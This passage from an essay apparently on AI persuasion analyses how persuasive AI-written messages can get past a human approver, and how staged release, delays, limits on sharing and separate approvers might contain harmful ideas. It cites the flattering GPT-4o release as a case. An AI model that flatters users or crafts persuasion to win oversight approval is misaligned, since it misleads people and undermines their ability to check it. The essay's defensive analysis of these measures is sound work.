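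A related difficulty, which Christiano acknowledged, is that the assistant doesn't see the messages the attacker threw away. It may be able to tell that a message is persuasive, but not whether the message is one of a few honest drafts or the best of hundreds. Christiano thought a pattern would emerge after several messages. Ten honest messages in a row, for example, would all be more persuasive than usual only about once in 1,000 cases, but by then Hugh would have read all ten.

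### Slowing the spread of an approved idea

Suppose a chatbot company first gives the fasting article to 1% of its million users. If 4% of readers adopt the fast, as before, about 2,000 people will fast and four will become seriously ill. A full release would make about 400 people seriously ill. The company can therefore prevent nearly all of the harm if it notices the four cases, connects them with the article and withdraws it.

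Withdrawal works less well if people pass the idea on themselves. At 6%, each adopter produces 1.2 more, so the number of adopters can keep growing after the chatbot stops recommending the idea. Suppose adopters tell their friends within two weeks but the illness takes six weeks to appear. By the time the first adopters fall ill, three more rounds of people have taken up the fast, and the total is more than five times the number who started. A trial has to last longer than the harm takes to appear, and participants can't tell others about the idea during that time.

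Small obstacles to sharing could greatly reduce the spread of such an idea. If each adopter told 15 people instead of 20, each would produce an average of 0.9 new adopters, and a chain would end after an average of ten adopters. A useful idea that spread equally well would also die out, so a general limit on sharing makes sense only where harmful ideas are common or especially damaging.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a delay, a small trial or a limit on sharing stops harmful ideas that an AI wrote and a person approved. Nor does anyone appear to have tested these measures on the prompts that Spiral Persona users share. A test would slow sharing in some groups and compare them with groups where sharing was not slowed.

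The evidence from similar cases is mixed. OpenAI's small user trial didn't stop the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o. A staged release would also have failed if the company had kept asking users whether they liked the model, because stages protect people only if someone measures the harm during each one.

We have better evidence that a delay would help Hugh himself. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell by about 85% over the following months. If Hugh had to approve an article again some months after first reading it, his judgment might be closer to what it would have been without the persuasion. The participants weren't approving anything, though, and few companies would wait months for a second approval.

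Keeping approvers apart has the most direct support, since groups whose members voted separately after a debate did better than individuals, while discussion didn't help. Neyman relays a much larger version of the idea from MacAskill, in which a future civilisation could try 100 ways of reflecting on its values in separate parts of the universe. If only ten ended up with good values, trade among the parts might still leave those values 90% satisfied. This is speculative and assumes the other 90 parts would be willing to trade.

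These limits work better when people can undo what they approved. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but it couldn't take back the advice the flattering version had already given. Although a company can stop recommending the fast and tell readers why, it can't recover the plans for a garage fusion generator once people have copied them. Releasing those plans to even 1% of users may therefore be too much.
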